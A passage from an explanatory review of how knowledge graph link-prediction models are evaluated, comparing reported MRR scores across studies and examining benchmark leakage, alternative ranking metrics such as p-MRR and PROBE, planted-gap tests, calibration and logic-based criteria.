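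| RotatE | 0.24 | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.336 |
| TuckER | – | 0.355 | 0.342 | 0.352 |

Reported scores for ComplEx range from 0.23 to 0.349, a spread as wide as the gap between the best and worst embedding models that Akrami and colleagues tested. TuckER scores 0.106 higher than ComplEx in their results and 0.003 higher in Gul and Bhat's collection.

RotatE scores about 0.33 in three of the studies and 0.24 in the fourth, by Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues. They trained their models with DGL-KE, a program designed for very large graphs, and used recommended settings instead of tuning for each benchmark. Their four models scored within 0.01 of each other, which suggests that the training set-up lowered all their scores on this small graph. I would not use that study's column to compare models.

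### Small graphs and large ones

Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues got low scores on FB15k-237, where ComplEx came last. On the large Freebase data, ComplEx came second, behind RotatE and ahead of DistMult and TransE. They take this as evidence that small benchmarks do not give a realistic picture of the models.

Graph size may well matter, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, since ComplEx was last on FB15k-237 by only 0.01. The change in order also depends on whose small-graph scores one uses. In Akrami and colleagues' figures, TransE is second of these four models on FB15k-237 and last on the large data. In Gul and Bhat's collection, the order on FB15k-237 is ComplEx, RotatE, DistMult, TransE, and only the first two change places on the large data. Some of the apparent effect of size is therefore probably an effect of training.

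The large data has its own problem, which is that over 60% of its triples are about music. RotatE had the best MRR on music, at 0.819 against TransE's 0.752, but TransE was best in all 11 other subject areas that Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues list. On facts about people, for example, TransE scored 0.853 against RotatE's 0.659.

These figures are also inconsistent for TransE. Weighted by the number of triples, the subject-area scores average 0.80 for RotatE, 0.71 for ComplEx and 0.70 for DistMult, which equal the study's overall scores. TransE's subject-area scores also average 0.80, but its overall score is 0.67. The 12 subject areas hold nearly 95% of the triples, so the remaining triples can't account for the difference. At least one set of TransE figures must be wrong. If the error is in the overall score, TransE, the oldest of the four models, ties with RotatE, the newest, on the large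 dataset.

### Choosing the metric

A developer can also report whichever measure suits the model. Gul and Bhat studied the effect of this choice using each model's mean rank, MRR, Hits@1 and Hits@10 on five benchmarks. On average over the benchmarks, DualE came first by mean rank, seventh by MRR and tenth by Hits@1. ComplEx came first by MRR and Hits@1 but sixth by mean rank. TransE came third by mean rank but 16th by MRR. Developers of all three could accurately describe their model as one of the best by choosing which measure to report.

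Gul and Bhat's remedy is to merge the measures into one score. They tried seven formulas from the field of decision-making with several criteria. The one they recommend, the Z-score, works as follows:

1. For each measure, compute the average and the standard deviation over all models.
2. Express each model's result as its distance from the average, in standard deviations, with the sign set so that higher is better.
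3. Average these distances over the measures.

Six of the seven formulas, including the Z-score, put DualE first. The seventh put RotatE first.

A merged score hides the disagreement between measures without settling which one matters. It also keeps the faults of its inputs, including ConvKB's inflated MRR and any differences in tuning behind scores from different papers. One of Gul and Bhat's checks also looks faulty. They report that the merged rankings have correlations of about 0.95 or more with all four measures, which is impossible if the measures disagree as much as their own table of ranks shows.

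Their most useful result came from combining the scores on four benchmarks to predict the order of the models on the fifth. The best formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.53 with the actual order and identified the top model a quarter of the time. A model's lead on some benchmarks is therefore only a moderate guide to its rank on another.

### Foundation models that have seen the test graphs

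Most embedding models learn one graph and cannot make predictions about any other. Graph foundation models train on a few graphs and make predictions on new ones without further training. The best-known example, ULTRA, learns from three graphs how relations tend to connect with one another, and its developers tested it on 54 others. Many of these test graphs come from the same sources as the training graphs, including Freebase and WordNet.

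*SEMMA* reports overlap with the training data in 30 of the 54 test graphs. In some of these, the model has already trained on the triples it must predict, so a good score may reflect memory. In others, it has trained only on facts surrounding those triples, which helps less directly. A single shared triple was enough for a graph to count as overlapping, so the count of 30 is weak evidence of how much the scores rose.

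SEMMA introduces a model of the same name that adds the meaning of relation names to ULTRA's method. On all 54 graphs, its MRR was 0.374 against ULTRA's 0.365. On 22 graphs without overlap, the scores were 0.353 and 0.347, so its lead shrank by a third, from 0.009 to 0.006. The smaller lead is about the size of the standard deviation over five training runs, so it could be due to chance. On the seven of these 22 graphs whose entities and relations all appear in the training part of the same graph, ULTRA led by 0.300 to 0.295.

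### Gains that remain under fairer conditions

Newer models still win some comparisons that avoid these faults. In Sun and colleagues' reruns, which placed ties randomly and fixed test leakage, RotatE and TuckER beat ConvE on FB15k-237 by about 4% and 9%. After Akrami and colleagues cleaned YAGO3-10, RotatE's MRR was 13% above TransE's. They also compared methods on each of the 224 relations in FB15k-237's test set. TuckER had the best or joint best MRR on 91, RotatE on 55, AMIE's mined rules on 49 and TransE on 19.

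Simple methods also do much worse on FB15k-237 than on the leakier benchmarks. Pezeshkpour and colleagues built a model that scores a triple using only the types of short paths between its two entities. On WN18RR, it reached an MRR of 0.364 with about 2,000 parameters, while RotatE reached 0.478 with 40.9 million. On FB15k-237, it reached 0.181, about half of TuckER's 0.342, so the larger models have evidently learned something from FB15k-237 that short paths don't capture.

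However, none of these studies gave every model the same amount of tuning. Akrami and colleagues used each program's default settings. Tran and Takasu (2025), in *KG20C & KG20C-QA*, came closer to an equal comparison by giving the models embeddings of equal size, tuning the settings by random search and reporting the median of three runs. Their graph covers papers, authors, institutions and research fields from 20 computer science conferences. It has 16,362 entities and only five relations, none of which implies another, and they checked that the split left no duplicate or reverse triples for models to exploit.

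| Model | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec (ignores relation types) | 0.068 | 1.1% | 17.7% |
| CPₕ (an older tensor method) | 0.215 | 14.8% | 34.8% |
| MEI | 0.230 | 15.7% | 36.8% |

MEI's MRR is 0.015 (7%) higher than CPₕ's. With 7,448 test queries, luck in the choice of test triples would rarely produce such a gap. But MEI is Tran and Takasu's own model, and the result comes from a single graph that differs from the standard benchmarks.

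The gain from relation names is also larger in a test that requires them. *SEMMA* tests models on questions whose relations appear nowhere in the test graph's known facts. ULTRA cannot tell such relations apart, so it gives the same answers for all of them. The SEMMA model, which uses their names, raised MRR from 0.025 to 0.058 on one graph and from 0.098 to 0.180 on another. These tests have only 335 and 177 triples, and the scores are still low, but the improvement clearly comes from the relation names.

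The largest gain on FB15k-237 since 2013 came with language models. GS-Quant reached an MRR of 0.455, while no embedding model in these studies has a sound MRR above DualE's 0.365, however well tuned. The MRR of SSQR, a similar system, fell by 0.031 when Xie and colleagues reran it, which suggests how much of such a lead may depend on the set-up. A loss of that size would remove about a third of GS-Quant's lead over DualE. Tuning alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rest, although text the models had memorized may explain some of it.

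## Which other measures have been proposed, and do they cope better with missing facts?

Even with cleaner splits, fair tie rules and equal tuning, an unrecorded true answer still pushes the test answer down the ranking. Researchers have proposed many other measures, but few of them address this fault. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for judging how far a knowledge graph can be trusted, lists three limits of ranking scores: they depend on the number of candidates, they count unobserved triples as false, and leaked answers inflate them. A measure can fix one of these without fixing the others.

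### Giving less weight to the top ranks

MRR flattens as models improve because a single place matters so much near the top of the list. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest checking it against measures that fall off more slowly with the rank r:

- log-MRR averages 1/log₂(r + 1).
- p-MRR averages 1/rᵖ, with p between 0 and 1. At p = 1 it would be MRR.

The table gives the scores for Rosemère and for an answer ranked 1,000th. Rosemère ranked 9th after filtering but would have ranked 2nd without the seven unrecorded places above it. A first-place answer scores 1 on all three measures. The last column shows how much the expected score rises in the worked example with 43 true answers per query when a model's strength goes from 0.7 to 0.8.

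| Measure | 2nd place | 9th place | 1,000th place | Gain from strength 0.7 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| log-MRR | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| p-MRR, p = 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The seven missing facts reduce Rosemère's credit by 78% under MRR and by 31% under p-MRR. The stronger model's lead is also more than four times as large under p-MRR. By a rough calculation under the same assumptions, the standard deviation for one query is smaller too, at about 0.07 compared with 0.086 under MRR, so far fewer queries would be needed to tell the two models apart.

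On the family tree, the gentler measures followed true strength more closely than MRR did, and they also brought the curves of different models closer together. Yang and colleagues show this in plots but do not count how many pairs of models kept their order.

Gentler measures help less when a model is especially good at finding facts that the graph lacks. In the earlier example, model P was better than model Q at recognising both missing facts and test answers, yet it had the lower MRR. Under p-MRR with p = 0.25, both score about 0.51, so P no longer scores lower, but its score still doesn't show that it is the better model.

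A drawback of these measures is that they reward correct answers ranked too low for anyone to see. Someone who reads ten suggestions gains nothing from a correct one in 1,000th place, but p-MRR gives it 0.18. The choice of measure can also change which model scores higher. MRR and log-MRR favour a model with ranks 1, 2 and 50 over one with ranks 2, 2 and 5, while p-MRR with p = 0.25 favours the second model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and recommend using the gentler measures to check MRR, not to replace it. If both rank the models in the same order, that order is more credible.

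### PROBE: two adjustable settings

PROBE, a framework by Moon and colleagues, lets the evaluator choose how steeply the score falls with rank. It scores a rank r as 1/r^α, where α is called the sharpness, and then rescales the result so that first place always gets 1 and last place gets 0. At α = 1 the score is almost identical to MRR, at α = −1 it is a rescaled mean rank, and as α approaches 0 it becomes 1 − ln r / ln E, where E is the number of candidates. With α near 0, Rosemère would score 0.81 in 9th place and 0.94 in 2nd, and an answer in 1,000th place would still get 0.41.

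The second setting controls how much popular facts count. At 0, every query has equal weight, and higher values shift weight to unpopular queries. PROBE bases popularity on how often an entity appears in the graph and what share of its triples use the relation in question. Barack Obama appears in many triples but rarely as a member of a sports team, so a question about his team counts as unpopular. On FB15k-237, with the setting at 0, TuckER scores 0.353 and pLogicNet, a model based on logical rules, scores 0.324. At 0.8, pLogicNet leads with 0.110, and TuckER scores 0.098.

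Popularity weighting gives more weight to queries about obscure entities, which is reasonable because people who complete a graph usually want facts about its obscure parts. However, it does not identify missing facts. If those facts are concentrated around obscure entities, as Yang and colleagues suggest they may be, the weighting emphasizes the queries whose ranks are least reliable.

*How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (Moon, 2025) presented the first version of PROBE, which had both settings but no analysis of missing facts. The 2026 version adds a proof about sharpness. It starts from Yang and colleagues' formula for how fast the expected score rises with a model's true strength, and shows that this rate falls as α increases. Lowering α should therefore always make the score respond more to real improvement.

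That stops holding when α is too low, because the formula leaves out the test answers that the model fails to recognise. This barely affects MRR, where an answer ranked thousands of places down scores almost nothing, but at α = −1 such an answer scores 0.5 on average. With these answers included, the gain from strength 0.7 to 0.8 in the worked example is 0.009 at α = 1, about 0.064 at α = 0 and 0.050 at α = −1. With α near 0, model P also scores higher than model Q, at about 0.63 to 0.61.

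To test PROBE, Moon and colleagues reused the family tree:

1. They trained five versions of RotatE and five of ComplEx, with different settings.
2. They scored each version against all the facts and again against a test set made from 75% of them.
3. They did this with Hits@K, with PROBE, and with p-MRR at p = 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.25. The first of these is MRR.

They report that the ten versions often changed order between the two test sets under MRR, the other p-MRR settings and Hits@K, but largely kept their order under PROBE. They show this in plots and do not count the pairs that changed places, so the size of the improvement over MRR is unknown.

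The comparison with p-MRR is also puzzling, because with equal weights and α = 0.25, PROBE is p-MRR at p = 0.25 with its scale stretched. On a single graph, where nearly every query has the same number of candidates, the two must rank models in almost the same order, so any advantage over p-MRR has to come from a lower α or from the popularity weights. The test also compares each measure only with itself on the complete tree. A measure that is barely sensitive to the top ranks could pass easily and still be a poor guide for someone who reads only the first ten answers.

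The family tree does not test the hardest conditions, because its relations follow strict rules and the missing facts were chosen at random. Moon and colleagues do not report trying PROBE on the version in which the missing facts were chosen using one model's predictions. Neither group included a language model, which could know missing facts from text.

### Adjusting for the number of candidates

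A mean rank of 10 is excellent among a million candidates and no better than chance among 20. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, correct for this with the adjusted mean rank index:

1 − (mean rank − 1) / (expected mean rank under random scoring − 1)

A perfect model gets 1, a random one gets 0 and a model worse than random gets a negative score. With 20 candidates the expected mean rank is 10.5, so a mean rank of 10 gives 1 − 9/9.5, or 0.05. With a million candidates, the same mean rank gives 0.99998.

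Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, extended the idea to MRR and Hits@K. They subtract the score that random ranking gets and rescale so that a perfect score stays at 1. The correction is large on small graphs. Random ranking gets an MRR of about 0.23 on Nations and about 0.0007 on FB15k-237. TuckER had a higher MRR on Nations than on WN18RR, but its adjusted score was higher on WN18RR.

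Adjusted scores make results on graphs of different sizes more comparable, but they don't correct for missing facts. Rosemère is still ranked 9th. Hoyt and colleagues point out that the constants in the adjustment depend on the data set, not on any model's predictions. Every model on a benchmark therefore gets the same subtraction and rescaling, so the adjustment cannot change the models' order, even where missing facts have made it wrong.

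### Planting gaps and looking for them

Another approach creates gaps whose contents are known. Ordinary test triples are also true facts that someone held back, but each query tells the model which entity and relation to complete. In a planted-gap test, the model has to pick the deleted facts out of a mixed pool. Shihab and colleagues tested their system, BLADE, in this way:

1. Before training, delete some of the true triples of each relation.
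2. For each deleted triple, add unobserved triples with the same relation and, where possible, one of the same entities. These count as false.
3. Have the model sort the pool, and count the deleted facts among its first 500 choices. The limit stands for the number of suggestions that a human curator has time to check.

On FB15k-237, about 415 of BLADE's first 500 choices were deleted facts, compared with about 340 when Shihab and colleagues sorted only by the model's estimated probability of truth.

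Part of the difference comes from a step that combines the closed-world and open-world assumptions. Let t be the probability that a triple is true, and c the probability that the graph would record it if it were true. If the triple is absent, the probability that it is true anyway is

t(1 − c) / (1 − tc).

If a triple has t = 0.8 and the graph records 90% of such facts, its absence is strong evidence against it and lowers the probability to 0.29. If the graph records only 20% of them, the probability falls only to 0.76. At c = 1 the formula gives 0, which is the closed-world assumption, and at c = 0 it gives t, because absence carries no information. Adding this step raised the average area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, from 0.722 to 0.805 over five graphs.

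It is hard to estimate c, the probability that a true triple is recorded. The graph shows only how often triples are both true and recorded, so a low rate could mean that few of the triples are true or that editors record few of the true ones. Shihab and colleagues estimate c from the relation and the number of links each entity has, but they acknowledge that this does not identify the real reasons for gaps.

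Planted gaps are also easier to study than natural ones because they consist of facts that somebody recorded. Shihab and colleagues deleted triples within each relation, and Ieng and colleagues deleted 20% of all triples uniformly at random. Neither procedure reproduces the gaps that form when editors overlook whole groups of obscure entities. The false examples also come from unobserved triples, so a model loses credit when it finds a real missing fact among them.

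Among unobserved triples that nobody had planted, a panel of three language models accepted 240 of BLADE's first 500 choices. The panel accepted only 354 triples in the whole pool, so no ordering could have scored higher than that. Because the pools differ in their share of true triples, the drop from 415 for planted gaps to 240 here does not measure how much easier planted gaps are.

### Probabilities that mean what they say

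A curator who reads a fixed number of suggestions needs a good ranking, but a program that adds facts automatically needs to know how likely each one is to be true. A model is well calibrated if, among the triples to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are true. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions by probability and averages the gaps between each group's average probability and its share of true triples. *TRIAGE* uses this measure for graphs with a confidence score for each triple.

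Calibration error is computed from true-or-false labels, so missing facts distort it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 triples a probability of 0.8, and 800 of them are true, but the graph lacks 100 of those. An evaluator who counts missing triples as false finds 700 true triples and reports an error of 0.1 for a perfectly calibrated model. Developers often adjust a model's probabilities to fit validation data, and if that data has similar gaps, the adjustment would lower probabilities that were correct.

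Human-verified negatives avoid the problem. Shihab and colleagues measured calibration error on those in CoDEx-M and found 0.032 for BLADE and 0.049 for RotatE with adjusted probabilities. BLADE's error was 0.021 on easier negatives, which were merely absent from the graph. A calibration figure therefore applies only to the kind of candidates used to measure it.

BLADE's results, including those from the planted-gap test, need replication before anyone relies on them. Shihab and colleagues publish a table that divides the CoDEx-M triples into 20 groups from least to most probable. If the first group is paired with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, the average probabilities in each of the ten pairs add up to exactly 1, and so do the shares of true triples. Measurements almost never come out so symmetrical.

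### Graphs with logical rules

For graphs that come with logical rules, Mashkova and Hoehndorf propose four criteria for how a model should score entailed, contradictory and undetermined statements. Each is stricter than the last:

1. Discrimination: every entailed statement scores above every contradictory one.
2. Logical admissibility: no contradictory statement scores above an entailed or undetermined one.
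3. Monotonic faithfulness: contradictory statements score lowest, undetermined ones in the middle and entailed ones highest.
4. Probabilistic faithfulness: in addition, undetermined statements follow the order of their relative model count, the share of all possible worlds consistent with the rules in which the statement holds.

For example, with two individuals, three classes A, B and C, one relation, and the single rule that every A is a B, there are 576 possible worlds. The statement "anything related to an A is a C" holds in 425 of them, so its relative model count is 425/576, or about 0.74.

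Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested seven embedding models on a small pizza ontology and part of the Gene Ontology, using a reasoning program to sort the statements. None met all the criteria. On simple statements about pizza classes, TransE had the best MRR, at 0.20, but it scored contradictory statements at least as high as undetermined ones in 61% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. Using contradictory statements as negative examples in training reduced such errors in all 12 combinations of model and statement type, but MRR got worse in half of them.

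These criteria treat missing statements more carefully than ranking does, because they count a missing statement as false only if the rules contradict it. But they don't distinguish true undetermined statements from false ones. If the Curie example included a rule that people and prizes are different things, the triples that give Marie Curie and Marguerite Perey the Nobel Prize in Chemistry would both be undetermined. Each would hold in half of the possible worlds, although only Curie's is true. The criteria also need rules that make some classes mutually exclusive, which many graphs lack, and exact model counts are infeasible to compute for large graphs.

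### What a paper could report today

Several of these checks need almost no extra computation, because every evaluation already produces the ranks they use. A paper can report p-MRR next to MRR and note whether the order of the models changes. It can also report macro-averages, and separate queries with one answer from queries with many. When scores tie, Berrendorf and colleagues recommend using the average of the best and worst possible positions, which gives the same result on every run. Any comparison between graphs should include adjusted scores. A planted-gap test requires one more training run and is most informative if the deleted facts concern obscure entities.

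Publishing each model's top ten answers to every test query would take little effort and would let other people judge them later. No formula can replace those judgments, because whether LaSalle is in Quebec, for example, cannot be determined from the ranks. Every measure that tries to allow for missing facts without checking them relies on an assumption about where those facts are.

Checking a modest random sample of a model's unrecorded top-ten answers would show whether missing facts matter much for a benchmark. If about 8% of these answers are true, as in the pool that Zhou and colleagues judged, checking 300 would estimate the share to within about 3 percentage points. Ranking similar models would take far more judgments. Detecting a gap as small as the one between models L and A in that pool, about one percentage point, would take about 3,000 judged answers per model if each had its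 own random sample. Language models could do much of the checking, but people would still have to measure the language models' error rate on the same kind of plausible, highly ranked answers.
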